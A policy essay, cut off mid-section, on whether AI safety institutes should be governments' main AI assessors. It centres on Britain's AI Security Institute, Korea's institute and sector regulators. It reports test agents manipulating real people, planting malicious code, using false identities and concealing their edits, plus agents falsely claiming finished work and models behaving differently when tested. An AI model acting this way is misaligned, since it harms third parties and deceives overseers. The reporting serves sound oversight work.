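# Should AI Safety Institutes Be the Main Government Body for Assessing AI Systems?

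## What AI safety institutes are and what assessing an AI system involves

An AI safety institute is a government-backed expert body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks, usually without legal power to compel anyone. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. Their spread has raised the question of whether they should be the state's main assessors of AI, or whether that role should go to regulators, standards bodies, intelligence agencies or independent auditors. Much of the disagreement arises because "assess" covers several jobs that different bodies can do.

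### How the institutes arose and spread

AI safety institutes originated in Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, to concentrate official work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November, as Araujo, Fort and Guest recount in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). The last change coincided with a summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments signed a declaration on AI risk. They were most worried about "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and especially about its risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. According to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, also got the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to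 promise that British testers could examine models before release.

The US institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, with about a dozen staff and $10 million. Japan set up a third in February 2024. Araujo and colleagues call these three the first wave. All three were government bodies built around technical specialists, and they focused on the safety of advanced systems rather than general AI policy. None had regulatory powers, which Araujo and colleagues think helped, because a small body that could not impose fines could move quickly and stay out of political fights. Without such powers, the institutes also needed companies' consent to get access to their models. Araujo and colleagues suggest that government status probably made this consent easier to get, since a company that refused might expect tougher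 laws. If they are right, an institute's access depends partly on the chance that another body will be given legal powers, and it could weaken if that becomes less likely.

Both original institutes have changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI in 2025 and then CAISSI in 2026.

Japan's institute began as a coordinator. It belongs to an agency of the economy ministry and announced early on that it would do no research and development of its own. Araujo and colleagues expected it to import tests that other institutes had built. That role may be changing, since a coordinating office would probably not need as many specialists as the institute reportedly plans to have. In September 2026, 김 (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*, cited figures from a South Korean lawmaker's office that put the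 institute's specialist staff at 31, rising to 60 within the year and to about 200 in the long term.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 and later gave it a basis in statute through the AI Basic Act. The Act passed in January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET. This legal basis does not in itself give the institute legal power. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's English text (2026), Article 12 covers the institute, while separate articles cover investigations and administrative fines. At the opening ceremony, the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said it would support Korean companies "rather than working as a regulatory body", The Korea Times (2024) reported.

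Governments agreed on the idea of an international network of institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the Seoul text set no specific goals or mechanisms. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the title and renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is the coordinator, and a UK government press release presented the change as a return to the science of measurement.

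In practice the network exchanges methods. Its members met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes as advice for third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out a model's full ability. A few months earlier, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) had called the network's coordinating function "increasingly nominal", citing the US withdrawal from joint testing. The guidance answers that criticism only in part, because agreeing on how to test is much easier than exchanging results. In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) had predicted that exchanging results would be difficult because findings about a model are often commercially sensitive and can involve national security, and because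 the members work under different legal mandates.

### Four tasks inside one word

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An assessment is the process of gathering evidence about an AI system, including evaluations, and judging the system against a criterion. Most confusion in this debate comes from treating the two as the same and from assuming that a judgement automatically leads to action.

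Suppose a government worries that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. Somebody first has to write a criterion for how much help is too much. Somebody then has to test the chatbot, perhaps by giving it to one group of volunteers and only a search engine to another, then comparing how far each group gets with a harmless stand-in task. Somebody has to judge whether the difference meets the criterion, given the small sample and whatever safeguards the developer plans to add. Finally, somebody has to act on that judgement by delaying the release, restricting a feature, imposing a penalty or allowing the release.

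If no public body is involved, the developer does all four tasks. Every proposal for public assessment would have someone else take over or repeat at least one of them.

Institutes began with testing, and some have expanded their work more than others. The UK institute does not declare any system safe, as Kore and Dhawan note, so it tests and reports without issuing a pass or a fail. The Korean institute comes closer to setting the criterion. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* lists among its tasks defining which risks need to be managed nationally, such as models that could help produce chemical or biological weapons or get around human oversight. According to Araujo and colleagues, evaluations are appealing because passing or failing one should trigger a predefined action. This requires someone to set the pass mark and the action beforehand, and an institute without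 legal powers cannot make either binding.

### Who holds which task

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes or impose penalties. A sector regulator covers a single field, such as medicines, finance or aviation. A standards body writes agreed technical specifications or measurement methods, which are voluntary unless a law refers to them. An independent auditor is an outside organisation that checks a developer against a stated criterion and reports the result. Some recent proposals add the verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the state to certify that developers meet outcomes the state has set.

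| Body | Writes the criterion | Tests | Judges the result | Acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Sometimes, as guidance | Yes, its central work | Sometimes, as advice | No |
| Regulator | Often, within limits set by law | Sometimes; often relies on evidence from others | Yes | Yes |
| Standards body | Yes, its central work | Rarely | No | No |
| Independent auditor | Usually works to someone else's | Yes, or checks the developer's own tests | Yes | Only by withholding approval |

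Some bodies fit more than one of these rows. NIST is a standards body that also houses the US centre. The European AI Office is a regulator that enforces the EU's AI Act, and it has a safety unit that does much of what an institute does.

### One model, from access to release

Outsiders cannot test a new frontier model until they have access to it. A tester with black-box access can send questions and read the answers, while one with white-box access can also look at the model's internal workings. It also matters whether the tester gets the model before or after the final rounds of training that shape its behaviour, since the later version may refuse requests that the earlier one would have answered. Variengien and Martinet warn that the ordinary customer interface, which voluntary promises tend to provide, may not be enough for a thorough evaluation. An institute normally gets its access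 by agreement. A regulator could demand access where a statute allows, and an auditor would rely on a contract with the developer or on a law requiring the developer to hire an auditor.

Evaluators next choose what to test. In a paper written for the network and summarised by UK AISI, the French institute advises evaluators with limited time to settle first which decision their work will inform, who it is for, and which results would change the next step. A standards body can help at this stage without access to the model, by specifying how to run and score a benchmark so that two laboratories get comparable results.

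The tests fall into a few types. Automated question sets measure knowledge and skill. In red-teaming, experts attack the model to make it misbehave. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it, and agent tests give the model tools and a goal and record what it does. Agent tests are becoming expensive. Kim, the Korean director, explained why to the ZDNet Korea reporter 김 (2026) in *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*. Evaluators once tested hacking ability with separate puzzles, but now they have to follow the model from finding a flaw to entering a system and reaching its target, many times over. Kim added that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a foreign score does not establish that a model is safe for Korean users. Only government bodies with clearance can check a model's answers against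 classified weapons knowledge, which gives institutes and intelligence agencies an advantage that a private auditor would struggle to match.

Then the testers write a report. The developer nearly always sees it, but ministers, a regulator or the public may not. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about aims and methods while withholding details such as weapons-related test questions or working attacks on safeguards.

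The last step before launch is the release decision. In a voluntary system, the developer makes it, with the report as advice. A regulator could impose a condition or a ban if the law allowed it, and under a certification scheme the auditor's refusal to sign might stop the launch. The process may continue after release. Kore and Dhawan cite researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who point out that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. A result for the version tested in March may be a poor guide to the one on sale in June.

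### Five questions to ask of any assessor

An assessor can be judged on what secures its access to the models, who pays and appoints it, whether it has the skill and staff, what can follow from a bad result, and who sees the findings. An assessor can do well on some of these and fail on others, and the Korean institute is an example.

The institute's access improved on paper in 2026. It signed an agreement with OpenAI in June, and the science ministry signed others with Google DeepMind and Anthropic (이, 2026, *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*). Yet in November Kim still named access as a problem to solve. Kim said that companies do not grant access merely because evaluators want it, and that the institute would need diplomacy and law to get it.

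Funding and appointments matter because they can lead to capture, in which an assessor's judgement shifts to favour the companies it assesses or the politicians it answers to. An auditor that depends on developers' fees risks capture by industry, while an institute inside a ministry risks capture by politicians. Korea's institute is part of a state electronics research institute, and the lawmaker Lee Jeong-heon wants to amend the AI Basic Act to give it its own budget and control over hiring. Closeness to industry can also affect a publicly funded body, and Araujo and colleagues list it among the main criticisms of the first wave of institutes.

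The Korean institute's weakest point is capacity. Figures from Lee's office, which 김 published, showed six people doing technical evaluations on five servers, two of them rented. The budget was 8.9 billion won, about a fourteenth of Britain's, and the office doubted that the equipment could properly test the largest models. Judging whether a model helps with chemical weapons takes different expertise from judging whether it fosters addiction in teenagers, and Kim wants private specialist firms to do much of this work.

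A bad result has no automatic consequence. Kim told 김 that the institute supplies evidence but does not license or halt releases, and that companies and the government make the decisions.

The institute tested 42 models between January 2025 and April 2026 and published little more than their names and the items tested. Its first detailed report, a joint study with Singapore in June 2026, found that agents that were good at their tasks could still mishandle sensitive data, and that some claimed to have finished jobs without running the necessary tools. The report identified the models only by letters. 이 reported that Kim has promised to publish as much as possible from now on, unless the company concerned refuses. That exception lets developers keep damaging results from the public.

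### Main tester or main decider

Calling an institute the "main assessor" can mean that the government relies on its evaluations more than on anyone else's, or that its judgement settles whether a model may go on sale. The first role requires skilled people, computing power and good access to models. Those resources are of little help in the second role, which requires a mandate from the legislature, a fair procedure, a route of appeal and the means to enforce orders.

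People who disagree about institutes are often discussing different problems, some about testing and others about who decides. Kore and Dhawan report that some critics fear governments will use institutes to delay or replace stricter regulation. That concern is about who decides, so even excellent testing would not address it. An institute with six evaluators and five servers has a testing problem, which new legal powers would not fix unless they came with money.

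Combining testing and regulation in one body lets the people who find a danger act on it. It may also make developers more guarded, because an engineer who shows a tester an embarrassing weakness is showing it to the authority that can fine the company. Keeping the roles separate protects candour but creates a gap between the report and the decision. A law can narrow that gap by requiring a regulator to respond to the findings within a set time.

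## The UK AI Security Institute: expert testing without legal powers

The UK institute has more money and closer relations with developers than most of its counterparts, so it is the fairest test of what an assessor can achieve without legal powers. If the leading companies stop cooperating with it, they will have even less reason to cooperate with an institute as small as Korea's.

### Money, people and place in government

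Judging by the South Korean lawmaker's figures, the institute's budget is roughly 125 billion won, or over £60 million, a year. The institute reports more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget added another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so the institute will have to share that sum with other programmes.

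The institute calls itself a "startup in the government", and the idea has worked best in recruitment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with bringing top technical people, some from Google DeepMind and other leading developers, into the civil service on lower salaries than companies pay. Herbie Bradley, who helped set the institute up, told the think tank CEPA that it succeeded because it had early political backing, freedom to operate, funding and talent. CEPA's commentary praises the institute throughout, but its author is a Google Public Policy Fellow and the institute tests Google's models, so the praise needs some caution.

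The institute is formally a directorate, a division of a ministry. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but by September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was working from the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute has also been close to the prime minister. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) noted that Jade Leung was its chief technology officer while also serving as Keir Starmer's AI adviser. She became the institute's vice-chair in September under Starmer's successor, Andy Burnham. This closeness gets findings to the top of government quickly. It also leaves the institute exposed, because ministers can rename or redirect a directorate without a new law.

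The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* objected to the institute's new partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. AI Now, an American research group, saw the partnership as a turn towards using frontier AI for defence and national security, and warned that the models themselves have security weaknesses. The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, presented the change as part of safeguarding national security and protecting citizens from crime. In an accompanying letter, Kyle added that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

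The institute's later work supports Kyle on that last point, since its most alarming finding of 2026 concerned agents that nobody had told to misbehave. Its remit is still narrower than AI in general. CEPA's commentary acknowledges that the institute does not cover every threat, and that specialists outside government have developed alongside it. These include METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models can act and copy themselves autonomously, and Apollo Research, a London company that looks for deceptive behaviour.

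### Access by agreement

No British law requires a developer to show the institute anything. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and its access comes from agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. These agreements have been valuable. In June 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release.

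Voluntary access can also give the institute more than ordinary customers get. Developers add filters, called classifiers, to released models to detect and block dangerous use. As a trusted partner, the institute can switch off the filters for cyber attacks and measure what the underlying model can do. An outside tester using the public product would struggle to tell whether the model was unable to write an attack or a filter had blocked it.

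### What the tests have found

The institute's best-known measurement tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can finish on their own. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it, however fast the model works. Evaluators give each model tasks of many lengths, find the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, and plot that length against the model's release date. If that length grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals.

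In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that task length had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) gives the figures the institute later supplied to the prime minister. The doubling time was eight months at first, had dropped below five by February, and was shorter still for the strongest models released since. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, and doubling every five months by about 5.3. The institute calls the set of tasks narrow, and a trend on set exercises doesn't show how a model would do against a real network with people defending it.

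A second evaluation compared closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this result for planning, because it suggests how long defenders have after a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, whose developer can restrict its use, before it appears in an open model that nobody can withdraw. The institute doesn't need a developer's permission to test the open models, since it can download them.

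GPT-5 is the clearest case of a test changing a product. Before OpenAI released it in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that, according to CEPA, would have allowed users to develop biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before launch, without any legal order to do so. CEPA's wording probably overstates the danger, because a user who gets past a safeguard obtains answers but must still do the laboratory work.

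The institute's work on Anthropic's Claude Mythos served mainly as a warning to others. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release, and CEPA describes the institute as the only non-American body with access to judge its safety. Within a week the institute published an evaluation that found Mythos could break into critical infrastructure previously thought secure. On 15 April 2026 two ministers told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) that new models were becoming capable of attack work that had once required rare expertise. The ministers acted on the institute's evidence, but it was Anthropic that decided to withhold the model.

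The institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA. The much smaller Korean institute has tested more, so the number of models tested is a poor measure of the depth of the testing. Other organisations' use of its methods is a better sign of the British institute's standing. It publishes its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools.

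### What a test can miss

In October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). Two of these gaps limit what any assessor can conclude, whatever its legal powers.

A success in testing is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model breaks into a test network, evaluators know it can break into that network. If it fails, they may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time, and someone more patient may later succeed with the same model. The failure may also be due to chance. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, ten attempts will all fail about 60% of the time, and an evaluator might record the task as beyond the model. A criminal who makes a hundred attempts has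 a better than 99% chance of at least one success. Ten failures out of ten are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 26%.

Evaluators can narrow this gap by removing the filters, giving the model good tools and many attempts, and letting it use the internet as a human attacker would. Each step makes a failure by the model more informative, but also makes the test more expensive and, as the institute discovered in July 2026, more dangerous.

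The other gap arises when a model detects that it is being tested. It may behave well for that reason but differently with customers, so a clean result would be weaker evidence than it seems. A bad result can also mislead, because an agent that takes its surroundings for a game may do things it would avoid if it took the people in them to be real. Evaluators cannot rely on asking the model whether it has noticed the test, since its answer may be inaccurate or shaped by the test. They can make tests more realistic or look inside the model for signs that it has noticed, but the second method requires white-box access that a company may not want to give.

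Critics add that testing a model by itself ignores the setting in which people use it. That objection is about what to test, whereas the first two problems would remain even if everyone agreed on what to test.

### The agents that attacked real people

Both gaps appeared in an accident at the institute in July 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in early August, describes the accident in unusual detail. Staff were comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must find a protected piece of data. They ran seven models through the ranges 122 times in all. The filters against cyber misuse were off, and the agents had open internet access to download tools.

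On the morning of 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within about an hour the team had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. A review of all 122 runs then found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, all directed at real people or organisations and all within the previous four days.

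In the most serious sequence, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. It researched the project's volunteers, created several false identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding assistants, to run harmful code. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

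Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35, but these rates are misleading because the runs were not independent trials. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and some agents built on what earlier ones had left.

No agent broke out of its sandbox, the sealed environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems, and the investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The institute still accepted much of the blame. Staff had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people or attacking outside targets. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. A low score from such a run would have reflected the faulty prompt as much as the model's ability, which is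 an example of the first gap. But faulty prompts don't explain every case, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The institute could not establish whether the agents knew their targets were real, and its analysis gave a "mixed picture". The episode is one of the most serious findings any evaluator has published if an agent knew the targets were real, but it reveals less about how the agent would treat real people if it believed the scenario was fictional. A regulator would need to respond quite differently in each case.

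The institute had left internet access open because it had judged the risk acceptable, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation and is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the usual way of running such tests "indefensible" after similar incidents at the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Control, ownership, perspective*, he praised the institute for being the only one of the three to say explicitly that it understood this.

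The disclosure counts in the institute's favour, since an organisation that cared mainly about its reputation could have published much less. But the institute detected and investigated the incident itself, and it was still settling the scope of an outside review by METR when it published its account. A government that made an institute its main tester would concentrate the most capable models, with their filters removed, in one set of laboratories. It would need somebody independent to inspect those laboratories, which few proposals for institutes mention.

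### Why having no powers might help

The first argument for the institute is its expertise. Few people can design a convincing test of a frontier model, and most of them could earn more at the companies that build the models. The institute has hired some of them, and a regulator that began recruiting today would compete for the same people.

Another advantage is access to secret knowledge, which the institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, used as part of its case for the institute. To judge whether a chatbot's advice on a pathogen is dangerous, an evaluator has to know which missing step has kept amateurs from succeeding. Sharing that knowledge with several competing private auditors would spread the information the test is meant to protect.

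The institute also takes no fee from the companies, so it avoids the pressure on a paid auditor to be lenient. But its reputation rests on early access to their models, and a developer it embarrasses could withhold the next one. Hiring from those companies, which CEPA credits with building trust, may also encourage leniency.

The institute should also be accountable to the public that funds it, as its founding document promised, but its record on this is uneven. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Business and Trade Committee complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for a reply. The date it was eventually offered fell in a recess, when its members would be away.

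The most distinctive argument is that developers may be more candid with a tester that cannot fine them. If a regulator asked a company to remove a model's filters, the company's lawyers would want to review each exchange. An institute gives the company free advice from skilled people and lets it fix a problem quietly. The GPT-5 repairs fit this account well.

They also show the limits of voluntary cooperation. Closing a dozen loopholes before launch is a small burden for a developer, which has its own reasons to want them closed. If the institute concluded that a company should postpone a launch for six months, the company would have much more reason to refuse. The threat of tougher laws may also explain some of the cooperation, as Araujo and colleagues suggested of the first institutes.

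Ministers have neither acted on the threat of legislation nor withdrawn it. In August 2026, shortly after the institute disclosed its incident, Narayan defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

### September 2026: a request from the White House

The institute had problems with access to models twice the following month. In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners", as quoted in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

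The second episode involved the institute's two most important partners. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies not to share the new models with the British testers until US authorities had tested them. According to the summary of that report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. US officials wanted to review the models before foreign partners saw them. A senior official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

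The companies' response is less certain. Kelly wrote that the institute would not get access and counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had confirmed this to Kelly's publication, ITPro, when the article appeared. The reported request was for a delay, so the institute might have received the models later. But both companies had already launched them, so any later testing would have come after deployment, and any flaws it found would already have reached customers.

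If the official described the policy correctly, the institute had for some time needed consent from both the developer and Washington to get access. In June the British government told the House of Lords about the institute's early look at Mythos and Fable. That early access is compatible with an American review that came first and finished quickly. But the United States has run its own classified testing since June, and a foreign tester that has to wait for a slower review will often reach the model after its release. Bradley told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the US government was "very robust" and rested on Britain's place in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, but in September the institute did not get a place alongside the American testers.

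The dispute weakens the argument about trust less than it may seem to. The White House's reported reasons do not suggest that OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped trusting the institute, and a company can trust a foreign tester and still do as its own government asks. Anthropic's refusal earlier in the month is harder to explain this way, unless the same American policy lay behind it. But the dispute does undermine the idea that trust is enough, because good relations with developers gave the institute no claim on the models once a more powerful party objected.

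A British statute would have helped only partly. Parliament could forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, and a company under pressure from Washington could then cite its legal duty to have the model tested. But the models and most of the engineers are in the United States, and American officials could still tell the company to wait. British users would then probably get the model later. That delay might be worth accepting because it would restore testing before British release, but the institute would still not see the models first.

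Voluntary access remained uncertain two months later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote on 17 November that the institute's operating model had been "under threat" and argued that it should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. On 28 November Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind about the risks they were seeing. Burnham then asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they remained free to decline.

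### The letter of 29 November 2026

The institute can also influence policy by advising ministers. At the end of November, its directors sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page letter, which he asked them to publish the next day. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) went well beyond the results of individual tests. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the directors wrote that the prospect of systems improving themselves without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They found "significant limitations" in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI's abilities could outpace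 people's ability to oversee and control them, but added that they "remain highly uncertain".

The letter's figures on cyber tasks come from repeated measurements, but its view that self-improvement is closer is a judgement about where several trends are heading, made by people who see more unreleased models than almost anyone else in government. An official with only test scores could not responsibly make such a judgement, which is a good reason to have an institute even if some other body takes the decisions. However, most outsiders cannot check the judgement because they lack the directors' access.

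Burnham read the directors' conclusion, including its hedge, to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. The prime minister's own statement that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point" was more definite. The same day, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, to be chaired by the prime minister, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Burnham wants the group to agree four principles, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. The institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

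This is considerable influence for a body that cannot compel anyone to act, and Burnham's interest may make it harder for a company to refuse the institute. His interest also ties the institute more closely to one prime minister's programme. Its directors are now briefing the prime minister on the danger, helping to write the standards and offering to test companies' models against them. The institute still has no power to act on a bad result, and some critics in Britain want a separate regulator to have that power.

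## Britain's sector regulators and the call for a separate frontier AI regulator

Britain has no general AI regulator. Successive governments have left AI to the existing regulators of the sectors that use it. The medicines regulator deals with AI in medical devices, the financial regulator with AI in banks, and the data protection regulator with AI that handles personal information. In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was asked in a parliamentary question about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. He replied that AI has so many applications that Britain should regulate the vast majority of systems "at the point of use", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the exchange, *Artificial Intelligence: Safety* (2026). He added that the UK institute's job was to build up evidence for the government's decisions.

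The policy has support in both main parties. Lord Harper (2026), who belonged to the Conservative government that set it out, told the House of Lords in June that existing regulators should adopt common principles and weigh them against their duties on growth and innovation. He opposed a single AI regulator. The practical case for this view is good. A tool that scores loan applications and one that reads X-rays may share some technology, but they fail in different ways and hurt different people. The regulators of banks and hospitals already know those people and have powers to protect them.

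### A language model in a hospital

Suppose a company uses a frontier model to build a product that reads a patient's notes, drafts the discharge summary and suggests changes to medication. The UK institute may have tested the model. Its results would include whether the model helps with hacking or biological weapons, how easily people can get round its safeguards, and whether it exceeds its instructions when it works as an agent. Some of this is useful to a hospital, because if hidden text in a document can easily hijack the model, a product that reads letters from outside the hospital is at risk. But none of these results would establish whether the discharge summaries are accurate.

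The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is responsible for that question. In British law, software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or monitoring patients. The maker must state what the product is for and hold clinical evidence that it does that safely. For riskier devices, the MHRA oversees private "approved bodies" that check the evidence before sale. Unlike the institute, the MHRA can decide that a product is a device even if its maker disagrees, and can have an unsafe device taken off the market.

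The MHRA's question also needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose the product omits a drug allergy in one summary in 500. A score of 99.8% would look excellent in a laboratory test, but a group of hospitals writing 2,000 summaries a week would produce four of these errors every week. If the doctors who check the drafts catch three, one dangerous summary gets through. If they come to trust the product, check less carefully and catch only two, two get through, although the model is the same. No test of the model alone could have predicted that increase, because it depends on how carefully the doctors check.

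Some problems are not covered by either body. The company selling the hospital product may have gathered its clinical evidence on the March version of the model, which the developer then updated in June. The MHRA can question the company, but the company may not know what the developer changed. The institute may have tested the June version, but only for its ability to break into networks. A doctor might also paste a patient's notes into an ordinary chatbot. If the developer makes no medical claims for the chatbot, it may not count as a medical device, though data protection law and the doctor's professional duties still apply.

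Contracts can make this gap worse. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, criticised the freedom of large technology companies to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). It noted that deployers often have fewer resources and are badly placed to spot risks. A hospital, for example, has no means of inspecting the model inside a product it has bought.

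Sector regulators can therefore fine or restrict companies in their own field, but they have much less power over an American developer two steps up the supply chain. Their technical skill also varies. Narayan's April answer included a commitment to help regulators improve their AI capabilities, which suggests that ministers thought some of them needed help.

### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

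In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, based a wider criticism on this gap. It argued that testing models apart from their use gives little assurance, because safety depends on who uses a system, for what purpose and with what checks. It wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators on AI as people use it. It also wanted statutory powers, so that access to models and action on bad results would no longer depend on companies' consent.

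The argument about context is convincing for the hospital product and for most everyday uses of AI, but it is weaker for the dangers the institute was set up to study. A model that can find and exploit software flaws keeps that ability in any setting, including one chosen by a criminal. Sector regulators don't oversee criminals, and once the harm reaches a hospital or a power company, that sector's regulator can do little about the model. Tests of the model itself are most valuable for these risks, because the harm doesn't depend on a lawful product going wrong.

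The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard about other harms, including sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affected Black and Minority Ethnic people, software that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause, and face recognition in public places without consent. Most of these uses do not need a frontier model. Even an excellent evaluation of OpenAI's newest model would not uncover a biased prison tool built on older software. The institute moved further from such cases when it turned towards security in 2025, so even a much larger institute with the same remit would leave them to others.

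Britain has many sector regulators, and the human rights committee found that nobody co-ordinates them. Many laws may apply to AI, but the committee called the overall picture "patchy and confused", with gaps that leave some people without redress. It wants a new oversight body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed a milder reform since 2023. His bill would create an AI Authority to co-ordinate the existing regulators, find gaps between them and monitor risks that cut across sectors, as he explains in *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026). Holmes cites research by the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2025 in which 89% of the public supported an independent regulator. That figure doesn't show whether people want a co-ordinator like Holmes's, a regulator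 for the whole supply chain, or one for frontier models only.

The government has only partly met the Ada Lovelace Institute's demands. It has promised to strengthen sector regulators and has filled some individual gaps. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told MPs that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to bring previously unregulated chatbots within the law. But the government has not given the AI Security Institute any statutory powers. In the June Lords debate, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was chronically insufficient and "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

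### How the promised law lapsed

Labour had intended to go further. In 2024, while the party was in opposition, its shadow science secretary, Peter Kyle, said Labour would turn the voluntary codes for frontier AI into law and require the leading developers to disclose their safety data. *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*, a 2025 opinion piece in PoliticsHome, quoted his promise.

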